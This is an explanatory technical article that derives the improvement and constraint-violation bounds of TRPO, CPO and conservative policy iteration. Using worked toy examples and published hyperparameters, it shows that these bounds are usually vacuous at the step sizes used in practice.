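# Do Monotonic Improvement and Constraint Bounds in Deep Reinforcement Learning Ever Give Meaningful Numbers?

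## Returns, discounting and what makes a bound vacuous

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions, and training revises that network many times. Any one revision can make the agent worse. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, introduced an algorithm (TRPO) derived from a procedure "with guaranteed monotonic improvement". Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, extended the approach to safety limits with another algorithm, CPO. Theorems in both papers give an upper bound on how much one revision can reduce the expected reward, and the CPO paper also bounds how far a revision can overshoot a safety limit. Each bound is a formula that anyone who knows the settings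 of a training run can evaluate. The formula can be correct and still give a number too large to be useful.

### States, policies and returns

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The agent chooses actions according to a policy π, which assigns a probability to every available action in each state. *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook draft by Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022), gives navigation as the simplest example. The state is a location, the actions are steps north, south, east or west, and the reward is 1 on reaching the goal and 0 before that. The same model covers a travel-booking chatbot, where the state is the transcript so far, the action is the next statement and the reward depends on whether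 the trip gets booked.

The quantity to maximize is the expected discounted return:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

E is the average over the randomness in the policy and the environment. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives each step less weight than the one before. Murphy's book-length survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists two purposes for γ. It keeps the sum finite when the interaction has no fixed end, and it favors policies that reach rewards sooner. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17.

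One can read 1−γ as the chance that the interaction ends at each step. The interaction then lasts about 1/(1−γ) steps on average, which is called the effective horizon. This is 100 steps at γ = 0.99 and 200 at γ = 0.995. For a robot that acts ten times a second, γ = 0.99 gives a horizon of about ten seconds. Steps beyond the horizon still count: at γ = 0.99, those after the hundredth carry 37% of the total weight, and those after the five-hundredth carry 0.7% (own calculation). For tasks with a known, fixed length, γ can be 1.

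The value V(s) of a policy is its expected return from state s onward. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a first and then follows the policy. The advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), is how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. Suppose the policy in the navigation example walks straight to a goal 15 steps away. One step in the wrong direction turns 15 steps into 17, so its advantage is 0.843 − 0.860, or about −0.017 (own calculation). The theorems all contain a term ε, the largest size the advantage can take, though they define it slightly differently. ε_C is the same quantity computed on safety costs.

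The last ingredient is the discounted distribution of visited states:

d^π(s) = (1−γ) × [P(s₀ = s) + γP(s₁ = s) + γ²P(s₂ = s) + …]

d^π(s) is the share of discounted time that the policy spends in state s. If the interaction ended with probability 1−γ at every step, d^π(s) would be the probability that the agent is in state s when it ends.

### Why updates need a limit

Algorithms of this family learn from data that the current policy has just produced. The agent runs the old policy π for a batch of steps, estimates the advantages of the actions it took, and then looks for a new policy π′ that puts more probability on the better ones. The difficulty lies in predicting what π′ will earn. The true change in return is 1/(1−γ) times the average advantage of the new policy's actions, over the states that the new policy will visit. Nobody has data on those states yet. The algorithm therefore uses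 the states that the old policy visited:

surrogate change = 1/(1−γ) × E[A^π(s,a)], with s drawn from d^π and a from π′

This estimate is the surrogate, and the surrogate error is the difference between the true change in return and the change the surrogate predicts. For example, a longer stride may look better for a walking robot in every upright posture in the data, yet make the robot fall. It then spends its time on the floor, in states that appear rarely or never in the old data.

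Schulman and colleagues point out that the surrogate and the true return have the same value and the same slope at the old policy. A small enough step that improves the surrogate will therefore also improve the return, but this does not show how large a step is safe. Step size matters because small changes in a neural network's parameters can greatly change its performance. OpenAI's teaching page *Trust Region Policy Optimization* states that "a single bad step can collapse the policy performance". The collapsed policy then gathers the next batch of data, which makes recovery harder.

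A trust-region update deals with this by maximizing the surrogate only among policies close to the old one. Policies are close if their action probabilities are similar, since similar network parameters guarantee very little about behavior. The allowed policies form the trust region, and the user chooses its size, δ. OpenAI uses δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99 by default.

### Measuring the distance between policies

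In any given state, a policy is a probability distribution over actions, and two measures of distance between distributions p and q appear throughout this literature. Total variation distance is half the summed absolute difference:

D_TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common, and it equals the largest disagreement between p and q about the probability of any event. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

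KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x))

It is also 0 for identical distributions, but it has no upper limit, and swapping p and q changes its value.

In an example state with two actions, left and right, the old policy chooses each with probability 0.5 and the new policy chooses left with probability 0.6. The total variation distance is ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. The KL divergence from old to new is 0.0204, and from new to old it is 0.0201 (own calculation).

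The link between the two measures is Pinsker's inequality:

D_TV(p, q) ≤ √(KL(p‖q)/2)

In the example, Pinsker's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.101 for a true distance of 0.1, so it is nearly tight. The inequality is needed because the theorems' proofs use total variation, while the algorithms limit KL divergence. A KL limit of δ = 0.01 allows a total variation distance of at most 0.071, which for the two-action policy means moving from 50% left to about 57% left (own calculation). A policy has a separate action distribution for each state, so we also have to specify how to combine the distances across states. α is the largest total variation distance over all states, and δ_max is the largest KL divergence. The limit δ in the practical algorithms applies to the average KL divergence over visited states, which can be small while the maximum is large.

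Pinsker's inequality also shows how a true bound can become vacuous. Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, observes that total variation never exceeds 1, whereas the right-hand side of the inequality keeps growing with the KL divergence. Once the KL divergence passes 2, the bound exceeds 1 and rules nothing out. At a KL divergence of 3, for instance, it is 1.22. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality replaces the right-hand side with √(1 − e^(−KL)), which stays below 1 for every finite KL divergence. At 3 it gives 0.975 (own calculation), which rules out very little. For the small divergences in trust-region updates, however, Bretagnolle–Huber is looser than Pinsker by a factor of up to √2.

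### Limits on cost

A constrained Markov decision process represents safety requirements with costs, which the agent collects alongside rewards. For example, a robot might incur a cost of 1 for each step in which it touches an obstacle. The expected discounted cost, J_C(π), has the same form as the return, with costs in place of rewards. A policy is acceptable only if J_C(π) ≤ d, where d is a limit set by the designer. CPO maximizes reward under this constraint, using surrogates for both the return and the cost.

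The condition limits the average cost over episodes, not the cost of any single episode. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) states this explicitly for its own safe-exploration method, and adds that in practice one can only estimate the average from finitely many episodes. Its safety theorem guarantees only that the expected cost is below d, with high probability over the randomness of the learning process.

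A toy problem from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows how far single episodes can exceed a limit on average damage. Each time the agent goes left, it receives one unit of reward and one unit of damage; when it goes right, both stop accumulating. If expected damage may be at most c, the best policy that ignores the damage so far goes left with probability c/(1+c) every time. For c = 5, that probability is 5/6. Average damage is then exactly 5, but a third of episodes end with 6 or more units, and about one in six with 10 or more (own calculation). A policy that goes left five times and then right earns the same average reward, and its damage never exceeds 5. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the stricter requirement, that accumulated cost stay under the threshold with probability 1, as a separate problem, which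 the CPO theorem does not address.

Discounting weakens the constraint further. At γ = 0.99, a collision at step 500 adds less than 0.007 to the discounted cost (own calculation), so a policy can satisfy a limit that looks strict and still do most of its damage late in long episodes. Even a very tight bound on J_C would not fix either problem.

### Three grades of bound

An improvement bound is a lower limit on the change in return from one update. A violation bound is an upper limit on the expected cost of the policy after the update. To judge either bound, one needs to know the range of values that the change in return or the expected cost could take in any case.

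If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the value of any policy lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ), as Agarwal and colleagues note. That range is 0 to 100 at γ = 0.99 and 0 to 200 at γ = 0.995. No update can lose more than the whole range, so a theorem that limits the loss to 150 at γ = 0.99 is correct but adds no information. A bound is *vacuous* if it is no stronger than what the range of possible returns or costs already implies.

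A bound of 80 would be *non-vacuous*, since it excludes losses between 80 and 100 that the range alone allows. A bound is *decision-relevant* only when it is tight enough to change whether someone accepts an update or a deployment, which depends on the decision as much as on the theorem. For an engineer who can tolerate a loss of 5, a bound of 80 is too loose, and only a bound of 5 or less is enough. Similarly, with costs between 0 and 1, a limit of d = 10 and γ = 0.99, a violation bound of 120 is vacuous and one of 60 is non-vacuous, but if the system becomes unacceptable at a cost of 12, only a bound below 12 helps.

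The test does not depend on units. If rewards lie between some other minimum and maximum, the range of possible returns is the difference between them times 1/(1−γ), and ε scales in proportion. The test is also lenient, since any bound that fails it would also fail stricter tests based on the policy's current return or the episode length. A policy with a current return of 60 cannot lose more than 60, so a bound that allows a loss of up to 80 is already vacuous for that policy. Short episodes also narrow the range. Over 50 steps at γ = 0.99, the largest possible return is 39.5 rather than 100 (own calculation).

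### Guarantees for steps too small to use

A guarantee can also be empty in a way that comparing it with the range does not reveal. The limits on surrogate error shrink as the new policy approaches the old one, and the bounds of Achiam and colleagues are exactly zero when the two policies are identical. A small enough policy change therefore always produces an impressive number. The more important quantity is the certified step, the largest policy change for which an improvement bound still guarantees no loss.

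Schulman and colleagues write that with the penalty their theory recommends, "the step sizes would be very small", and Achiam and colleagues expect "too-small steps in practice" from the update their theorems cover. Both groups therefore use a different update that replaces the penalty with a fixed limit δ.

Suppose a bound certified only changes of up to 0.0001 in total variation per update. Moving one action from 50% to 90% probability would then take at least 4,000 updates. At OpenAI's default of 4,000 environment steps per update, that is 16 million steps, against 200,000 for an entire default training run (own calculation). The guarantee would be non-vacuous, but training under it would be too slow to be practical. A useful bound must therefore allow a step size at which the policy still learns at a tolerable rate and the limit on the loss is low enough to act on.

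## How the bounds are derived and where each step loses precision

The TRPO and CPO theorems start from the same formula, which gives the exact difference in return between two policies. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved the formula and used it to guarantee improvement for one restricted kind of update. Schulman and colleagues extended the guarantee to arbitrary policies, and Achiam and colleagues extended it to costs. Every later step in the derivations is an inequality, and four of these inequalities cause most of the looseness.

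### An exact identity for the change in return

For any old policy π and any new policy π′,

J(π′) − J(π) = 1/(1−γ) × E[A^π(s,a)], with s drawn from d^π′ and a from π′

The proof starts from the definition of an action's advantage, which is the expected value of r + γV^π(s′) − V^π(s). Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and V^π is the expected discounted return of the old policy from a given state. We then sum these terms along a trajectory of the new policy, weighting step t by γᵗ. The value of each later state cancels, because the step that enters the state adds it and the step that leaves subtracts it. This leaves the discounted reward that the new policy collects, minus V^π at the starting state. The average of the first is J(π′), and the average of the second is J(π).

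The identity holds however different the two policies are. The surrogate replaces d^π′ by d^π, so its error is

surrogate error = 1/(1−γ) × Σ [d^π′(s) − d^π(s)] × Ā(s)

The sum runs over states, and Ā(s) is the average advantage of the new policy's actions in state s. The error is zero if both policies visit the same states equally often, or if Ā is the same in every state.

### A two-state example

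Suppose an agent starts in a pit that pays −1 per step. It can stay or leave, and leaving takes it to a field that pays 0 per step forever. The old policy always stays. The new policy leaves with probability α at each step, so α is also the total variation distance between the policies in the pit. The discount factor is 0.99. (All figures for this example and its variants are own calculations.)

The old policy's return is −100. An agent that leaves gets a reward of −1 for the current step and 0 afterwards, so leaving has an advantage of 99, and Ā in the pit is 99α. The agent spends all of its 100 effective steps in the pit under the old policy, so the surrogate predicts a gain of 100 × 99α, which is 99 at α = 0.01 and 9.9 at α = 0.001.

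The surrogate overestimates the gain because it counts a chance of escaping the pit at every step, even after the agent has escaped. At α = 0.01, the agent spends only 1/(1−γ(1−α)) = 50.25 discounted steps in the pit under the new policy, so the true gain is 50.25 × 0.99 = 49.75, half of what the surrogate predicts. At α = 0.001, the agent spends 91 discounted steps there and the true gain is 9.0, so the surrogate is off by only a tenth.

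### Conservative policy iteration

Kakade and Langford controlled this error by mixing policies. In their algorithm, conservative policy iteration, the agent follows a target policy with probability α at each step and the old policy otherwise. The target is a policy whose actions have high advantages on average. For such mixtures,

J(new) − J(old) ≥ α/(1−γ) × [𝔸 − 2αγε/(1−γ(1−α))]

Here 𝔸 is the average advantage of the target's actions over the states the old policy visits, and ε is the largest absolute value of the target's average advantage in any single state.

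Until the agent takes its first action from the target policy, its states have the same distribution as under the old policy, so the surrogate is correct. By step t, the agent has taken at least one such action with probability 1 − (1−α)ᵗ. From then on, the proof assumes the worst case, in which the target policy's average advantage in the agent's state is −ε where the surrogate used +ε. Adding up this difference of 2ε over all steps, with discounting, gives the second term.

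The theorem also gives a recommended step size, α = (1−γ)𝔸/(4R), where rewards lie between 0 and R and 𝔸 is scaled by 1−γ to put it in units of reward per step. In the pit example, this gives α = 0.0025, with a guaranteed gain of 12 and a true gain of 20, out of a possible 99. The algorithm stops when it cannot find a target whose average advantage exceeds a chosen tolerance. This takes at most 72R²/tolerance² rounds regardless of the number of states, or 7,200 rounds for R = 1 and a tolerance of 0.1.

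*Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (2025) extends the algorithm. However, mixtures are poorly suited to neural networks because a mixture of two networks is generally not a network of the same size, so an exact implementation has to keep every earlier policy in memory. Schulman and colleagues wanted a guarantee that holds for any pair of policies.

### The TRPO theorem

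Let α be the largest total variation distance between π and π′ over all states, and let ε be the largest size of A^π(s,a) over all states and actions. Theorem 1 of Schulman and colleagues is

J(π′) − J(π) ≥ surrogate change − 4εγα²/(1−γ)²

Their main proof runs the two policies side by side using the same random numbers. When two action distributions are at most α apart in total variation, one can arrange the random draws so that both policies choose the same action with probability at least 1−α. The rest is bookkeeping:

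1. In every state, Ā is at most 2αε in size. The old policy's average advantage is zero by definition, the new policy chooses differently with probability at most α, and exchanging one action for another changes the advantage by at most 2ε.
2. By step t, the two runs have disagreed at least once with probability at most 1 − (1−α)ᵗ. Runs that have never disagreed are in the same state and add nothing to the error.
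3. Runs that have disagreed may be in different states, where the values of Ā differ by at most 4αε.
4. Summing over time with discounting gives a penalty of 4εγα²/[(1−γ)(1−γ(1−α))].
5. Replacing 1−γ(1−α) by the smaller number 1−γ gives the published form.

The last step only simplifies the formula, but it multiplies the penalty by 1 + γα/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, this factor is about 2 for α = 0.01 and about 11 for α = 0.1 (own calculation). Kakade and Langford's earlier bound kept the tighter denominator.

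The penalty is quadratic in α because the surrogate correctly accounts for a single disagreement between the policies. An error requires two disagreements, one that brings the agent to a state it would not otherwise have reached and another over which action to take there.

A second proof in the same paper shows where the horizon factors come from. It expands the difference in return exactly. The part the surrogate misses corresponds to an agent that follows the new policy for a stretch, deviates from the old policy, follows the old policy for a stretch, and deviates again. Each stretch contributes at most 1/(1−γ) discounted steps, one deviation contributes a factor of 2α, and the other contributes 2αε. Multiplying these together with a remaining factor of γ gives the penalty, 4α²γε/(1−γ)².

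ε contains another factor of the horizon, because an advantage is a difference between returns, and returns grow with the horizon. In the pit example, the reward never exceeds 1 in size, yet ε is 99. *PPO in the Fisher–Rao geometry* (Lascu, Šiška and Szpruch, 2025) restates the TRPO penalty using the largest reward R instead of ε, which gives 8γRα²/(1−γ)³. At γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1−γ)³ is one million. Doubling the effective horizon multiplies the penalty by about eight.

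Schulman and colleagues express the bound in terms of KL divergence by replacing α² with δ_max, the largest KL divergence over states. Their theoretical algorithm then chooses the policy that maximizes the surrogate change minus 4εγδ_max/(1−γ)². The old policy scores zero on this objective, so the chosen policy scores at least zero, and by the theorem its return is at least as high as the old policy's. This argument for monotonic improvement assumes that the advantages are known exactly.

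### The CPO theorems

In *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration*, Achiam (2016) argued that the largest divergence over all states can't be evaluated when the full set of states is unknown, and that it may make the bound needlessly conservative in a large state space. Achiam instead derived a bound that uses the average divergence over the states the old policy visits, which an algorithm can estimate from its data. CPO is based on this result.

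The derivation applies two inequalities to the formula for the surrogate error. Hölder's inequality separates the change in visited states from the advantages:

|surrogate error| ≤ 1/(1−γ) × Σ |d^π′(s) − d^π(s)| × max |Ā(s)|

A lemma then limits the change in visited states, or state shift:

Σ |d^π′(s) − d^π(s)| ≤ 2γ/(1−γ) × E[D_TV(s)], with s drawn from d^π

D_TV(s) is the total variation distance between the two policies in state s. In this derivation, one factor of 1/(1−γ) comes from the identity, because average advantages add up over the whole horizon, and the other comes from the lemma, because one changed action can alter every state that follows.

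Theorem 1 of Achiam and colleagues is slightly more general. Take any function f that assigns a number to each state, and replace the advantage by g = r + γf(s′) − f(s). Then

L/(1−γ) − P ≤ J(π′) − J(π) ≤ L/(1−γ) + P

P = 2γε_f/(1−γ)² × E[D_TV(s)], with s drawn from d^π

L is the average of (π′(a|s)/π(a|s) − 1) × g over the old policy's data, and ε_f is the largest size, over states, of the average of g under the new policy. If f is the new policy's own value function, P vanishes and the theorem becomes an equality. Computing that function is as hard as the original problem, however, so the practical choice is f = V^π. Three corollaries follow:

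- Corollary 1 is an improvement bound: J(π′) − J(π) ≥ surrogate change − 2γε/(1−γ)² × E[D_TV(s)].
- Corollary 2 is the same statement for costs, as an upper limit: J_C(π′) − J_C(π) ≤ surrogate cost change + 2γε_C/(1−γ)² × E[D_TV(s)].
- Corollary 3 allows √(½ × average KL divergence) in place of the average total variation distance in all of these.

A variant of the pit shows why costs need a penalty of this kind. A robot works in front of a locked gate. Beyond the gate every step costs 1, and the robot cannot return. The old policy never unlocks the gate or walks through it. At each step, with probability α, the new policy unlocks the gate if it is locked and walks through if it is unlocked. Unlocking has a cost advantage of zero because the old policy would never walk through, and the old data contain no states with an unlocked gate. The surrogate therefore predicts no added cost for any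 α. At γ = 0.99, the true expected cost is 0.8 for α = 0.001 and 24.7 for α = 0.01, while Corollary 2 gives limits of 2.0 and 196. The limit of 2.0 is within a factor of 2.5 of the true cost, but the limit of 196 is vacuous because no policy can cost more than 100.

The two propositions that users of these algorithms usually cite follow from the corollaries. In a trust-region update with limit δ, the old policy is one of the candidates and has a surrogate change of zero, so the surrogate change of the winner cannot be negative. Only the penalty is left:

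Proposition 1: J(π′) − J(π) ≥ −√(2δ)γε/(1−γ)²

For CPO, which also requires the surrogate cost to stay within the limit d, the violation bound is

Proposition 2: J_C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ)γε_C/(1−γ)²

Both assume that the algorithm solves its optimization problem exactly and knows the true advantages. Achiam also showed that if the advantage estimates are off by at most c in every state, the penalty gains an extra term equal to 2c/(1−γ) times the average total variation distance. This term has one fewer horizon factor, 1/(1−γ), than the main term.

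Applying Proposition 1 to CPO also requires the old policy to meet the cost limit, because the argument needs the old policy to be an allowed candidate and CPO allows only policies that meet the limit. Proposition 2 does not rule out a violation, and after one occurs, the lower bound on the return no longer follows for the next update.

### What ε and "tight" mean in CPO

In the TRPO theorem, ε is the largest advantage of any action, which does not depend on the update. In CPO, ε is the largest value of |Ā(s)|, where Ā(s) is the average advantage in state s under the new policy. The old policy's average advantage is zero in every state, so the CPO ε shrinks to zero as the new policy approaches the old one. The CPO ε is at most 2α times the TRPO ε. In the pit example with α = 0.01, the TRPO ε is 99 and the CPO ε is 0.99.

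The penalty in Corollary 1 is therefore quadratic in the distance between the policies, although the formula shows only one factor of that distance explicitly. Replacing ε with its upper limit and the average distance with the maximum gives 4γεα²/(1−γ)², which is the TRPO penalty. Neither replacement can reduce the penalty, so in total variation form the CPO bound is never weaker than the TRPO bound.

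Using the largest advantage for ε when evaluating Propositions 1 and 2 can make the result far too pessimistic. However, the correct ε depends on the new policy, so it can't be computed before choosing the update. δ doesn't limit ε in advance either, because it restricts only the average divergence, and the new policy may differ greatly from the old one in a few states. Without further information, the largest advantage is the only safe value.

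Achiam and colleagues call their bounds "tight", but claim only that all three expressions are zero when π′ = π. A bound can be tight in this sense and still be a hundred times too large for every actual update. Kakade and Langford use the word in a stronger sense. They remark, without giving the example, that a two-state problem attains their bound for every α.

### Four losses of precision

Hölder's inequality is exact only when Ā is +ε in every state that loses visits and −ε in every state that gains them. In the pit example, Ā is positive in the pit and zero in the field, so the inequality is loose by a factor of two. It can be much looser in large problems. If Ā is 50 in one state out of a thousand and 0.5 in the others, ε is 50, even when both policies visit the unusual state equally often. The penalty is then 100 times what it would be without that state (own calculation). Achiam and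 colleagues suggest that other versions of Hölder's inequality might give better bounds. *Trust Region Policy Distillation* (2026) still uses the step in a proof for language models.

The limit on the state shift assumes that the effects of a deviation never fade. In the pit example at α = 0.01, the lemma gives a limit of 1.98, about twice the true shift of 0.995. The limit is this close because leaving the pit is irreversible. If the agent instead fell back into the pit one step after leaving, the true shift would be 0.02, about a hundredth of the limit. Many real deviations are temporary like this, such as when a walking robot takes one odd step and recovers its gait.

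The lemma can also become vacuous by itself. The summed absolute difference between two distributions is at most 2, but at γ = 0.99 the lemma's limit exceeds 2 once the average total variation distance exceeds 0.0101 (own calculation). Beyond that point, replacing the lemma's limit with 2 gives a smaller penalty, 2ε/(1−γ), which has one fewer horizon factor. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) makes a similar substitution for a class of generative models to get a better bound for large updates.

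Pinsker's inequality is nearly exact for an action that the old policy chooses about half the time, as in the earlier example of a change from 50% to 60%. It is much looser for rare actions. If a policy raises an action's probability from 1% to 2%, the total variation distance is 0.01, but Pinsker's inequality gives a bound of 0.039. This makes a penalty that squares the distance 16 times larger (own calculation). Corollary 3 loses more precision because it takes the square root of an average instead of the average of square roots. Suppose the KL divergence is 1 in one percent of visited states and 0 in the rest. Then the average total variation distance is at most 0.007, but Corollary 3 uses 0.07.

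In that case, the average KL divergence is 0.01, which satisfies a limit of δ = 0.01, but the maximum, δ_max, is 1. The TRPO theorem needs δ_max, so its penalty is 100 times what inserting δ would give. The average also leaves out states that the old policy never visits. *FERPO* (Sanokowski, Sarmadi and Khadiv, 2026) states that its limit on the average does not guarantee the worst-state bound. Corollary 1 removes the maximum from the divergence but keeps one in ε. Lascu and colleagues get a penalty that uses the average of the squared distance, provided the old policy's data sufficiently cover the states that a deviation can lead to.

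### The theorems on the two-state example

Constants in this literature are hard to compare because papers differ in how they define ε, whether they scale returns by 1−γ, and the direction in which they take the KL divergence. Schulman and colleagues measure it from the old policy to the new one, while Achiam and colleagues measure it from the new to the old. The TRPO paper also uses D_TV² ≤ KL, although Pinsker's inequality gives the tighter D_TV² ≤ KL/2, so Sanokowski and colleagues have 2 where the KL version of the TRPO penalty has 4. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026), for example, still uses the original 4 in the total variation form.

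The table applies the main versions of the bound to the pit example (own calculations). The surrogate gain is 99 at α = 0.01 and 9.9 at α = 0.001. Subtracting the penalty from this gain gives the guaranteed change.

| Bound | Penalty, α = 0.01 | Guaranteed change | Penalty, α = 0.001 | Guaranteed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact result | 49.25 | +49.75 | 0.89 | +9.0 |
| Kakade and Langford | 98.5 | +0.5 | 1.8 | +8.1 |
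| Achiam and colleagues, Corollary 1 | 196 | −97 | 2.0 | +7.9 |
| Schulman and colleagues, Theorem 1 | 392 | −293 | 3.9 | +6.0 |
| Lascu and colleagues, TRPO bound in terms of reward size | 792 | −693 | 7.9 | +2.0 |
| Schulman and colleagues, KL version | 39,401 | −39,302 | 3,922 | −3,912 |

At α = 0.01, the TRPO theorem allows a loss of up to 293, although the full range of returns is only 100. The bound is vacuous because the old policy already has the lowest possible return, so no update can make it worse. Corollary 1 allows a loss of up to 97, which is slightly less than the full range but still vacuous for this policy. At α = 0.001, however, the TRPO theorem guarantees a gain of about 6, and the true gain is 9.

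In this example, the TRPO theorem certifies a step of α = 0.0025. The guaranteed gain is largest at half that step, (1−γ)/(8γ) or 0.0013, where the theorem guarantees a gain of 6.25 and the true gain is 11.1. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) derives the same expression as the radius to which TRPO's theoretical penalty confines an update.

Pinsker's inequality is loosest in the last row of the table. The old policy never leaves the pit, so for small α the KL divergence from old to new is about α rather than α². The penalty is then at least 396 times the surrogate gain for every α, so the KL version certifies no step. CPO uses the KL divergence in the reverse direction, which is infinite here because the new policy takes an action that had zero probability under the old one. Neural network policies usually give every action some probability, which keeps the divergence finite, but the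 loss of precision is still large for actions that the old policy almost never took.

### How far a general bound could be improved

The size of the surrogate error in the pit example is exactly εγα²/[(1−γ)(1−γ(1−α))]. Before its final simplification, the TRPO penalty is exactly four times this error for every α. After the simplification, it is 4.4 times the error at α = 0.001 and 8 times at α = 0.01. For small α, the surrogate error in this environment grows as α²/(1−γ)², so a theorem that covers every environment cannot have a penalty that grows more slowly.

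Even the constant can be tightened only a little. In a variant of the example, an agent that has reached the field loses 99 in reward whenever it chooses to leave again. The old policy never does this, so its values and the surrogate do not change. The new policy has an average advantage of +99α in the pit and −99α in the field, which is the extreme case for Hölder's inequality. The surrogate error doubles and equals Kakade and Langford's penalty for every α, so this variant attains their bound exactly. At α = 0.02, the surrogate predicts a gain of 198, while the true return falls by 65.

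The constant 2 in Corollary 1 is therefore the smallest possible, and the 4 in the TRPO theorem could at best become 2. If a bound is a hundred times too large, halving it still leaves it fifty times too large. A much better guarantee has to exclude environments like these, for example by assuming that the agent recovers quickly from a deviation, or that no single action changes the return by much.

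## What the bounds say at published settings

Achiam and colleagues trained CPO on simulated robots with γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01. With these two settings, Proposition 2 becomes a number once we choose a value for ε_C, the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. (The settings below come from the papers. The results computed from them are own calculations.)

J_C(π′) ≤ d + √0.02 × 0.995/0.005² × ε_C ≈ d + 5,629 ε_C

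If the cost of each step is between 0 and 1, no policy can have an expected discounted cost above 200. With a limit of d = 10, the bound is above 200 when ε_C exceeds 0.034.

A single state at the edge of the safe area can push ε_C far above 0.034 if stepping out adds 10 to the expected future cost. A KL divergence of 0.01 in that state lets the new policy raise the probability of stepping out by up to 0.07. That increase alone makes ε_C 0.7 and the bound about 3,990, which is 20 times the highest cost any policy could incur. With the same increase, the bound would be vacuous even if stepping out added only 0.5, which is less than the cost of a single step outside.

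### CPO's five tasks

Achiam and colleagues used two kinds of task. In Circle, a robot earns reward for running in a wide circle and incurs a cost of 1 for each step outside a narrower safe area. In Gather, it collects apples and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb it touches, out of eight. In most episodes the cost can't reach 200, because the episode is too short or has too few bombs, so the bound becomes vacuous at even smaller values of ε_C.

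| Task | Steps per episode | Limit d | Largest possible cost | Bound is vacuous above ε_C = |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Circle | 50–65 | 5 | 56 | 0.009 |
| Ant-Circle | 500 | 10 | 184 | 0.031 |
| Humanoid-Circle | 1,000 | 10 | 199 | 0.034 |
| Point-Gather | 15 | 0.1 | 8 | 0.0014 |
| Ant-Gather | 500 | 0.2 | 8 | 0.0014 |

In the Circle tasks, CPO constrained a stricter cost that included a predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state. Including this probability doubles the range of possible costs and roughly doubles the values in the last column.

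Capping the state shift at 2, as in the previous section, reduces the excess from 5,629ε_C to 400ε_C. With d = 10, the bound is then non-vacuous for ε_C below 0.475. In the example at the edge of the safe area, the bound falls from 3,990 to 293, which is still vacuous.

In Point-Gather, the bound is also loose because the formula uses the effective horizon of 200 steps, while an episode lasts only 15. Repeating the derivation for 15 steps, with a KL divergence of 0.01 at each step, gives an excess of about 15ε_C. That bound is non-vacuous for ε_C up to about 0.5, but ε_C would have to be far smaller to support a limit of 0.1 bombs per episode.

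### How small δ would have to be

Suppose ε_C is 1 and the designer will accept an expected cost of d + 1. Proposition 2 then requires δ to be about 3×10⁻¹⁰, roughly 30 million times smaller than the published value. For small steps, KL divergence grows with the square of the step size, so each update would be about 5,600 times shorter.

This overstates the problem somewhat, because ε_C depends on the new policy and shrinks along with the step. If ε_C is 1 at δ = 0.01 and falls in proportion to the length of the step, δ = 1.8×10⁻⁶ is small enough. Updates are then 75 times shorter than the published ones, so at 50,000 environment steps per update, covering the distance of one published update would take 3.75 million environment steps. This calculation assumes that ε_C shrinks in every state, which a limit on the average divergence does not ensure.

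The update that CPO's theory supports adds a penalty to the surrogate cost and requires the total to stay within the limit d, instead of using a fixed δ. At γ = 0.995, the penalty is 56,286ε_C times the square root of the average KL divergence. If ε_C is 1 and the surrogate cost stays the same, a policy that is 1 unit below its limit can move only 3×10⁻¹⁰ in KL divergence. Achiam and colleagues note that this problem always has a solution if the first policy meets the limit. This does not show that the agent can learn, because leaving the policy unchanged counts as a solution.

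### Losses in return

Proposition 1 bounds the loss in return by the same expression. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the largest possible return is 1/(1−γ), and dividing the bound by it gives √(2δ)γε/(1−γ). The table shows this ratio at δ = 0.01. The last column gives the δ that would limit the loss to 1% of the largest return if ε were fixed at 1.

| γ | Largest return | Possible loss | Loss as a multiple of the largest return | δ for a 1% loss |
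|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 12.7ε | 1.3ε | 6×10⁻⁷ |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1,400ε | 14ε | 5×10⁻⁹ |
| 0.995 | 200 | 5,629ε | 28ε | 1×10⁻⁹ |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 141,280ε | 141ε | 5×10⁻¹¹ |

At γ = 0.9, the bound excludes some losses for ε up to 0.79, which a cautious update could plausibly satisfy. At γ = 0.999, it does so only for ε below 0.007. Capping the state shift at 2 replaces the last three multiples with 2ε, so the bound then excludes some losses for ε below 0.5. With the cap, the multiple no longer depends on the horizon, but it also no longer depends on δ, so a slightly smaller step doesn't improve the guarantee.

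Lowering γ could tighten the bound, but it also changes the agent's objective. At γ = 0.9, an event 50 steps ahead has a weight of only 0.5%. For a robot that acts ten times a second, 50 steps is five seconds, so even a tight bound on that return would do little to rule out a fall five seconds later.

### The TRPO theorem at TRPO's settings

The appendix of the TRPO paper lists γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01 for both the simulated robots and the Atari games. The KL version of the theorem then has a penalty of 39,600 × ε × δ_max, where ε is the largest advantage of any single action. TRPO does not limit δ_max, but if it happens to be 0.01, the penalty is 396ε, against a largest possible return of 100. The sharper form of Pinsker's inequality halves the penalty to 198ε. Proposition 1 also gives 198ε if we replace its own ε with the largest value that the new policy's average advantage could have.

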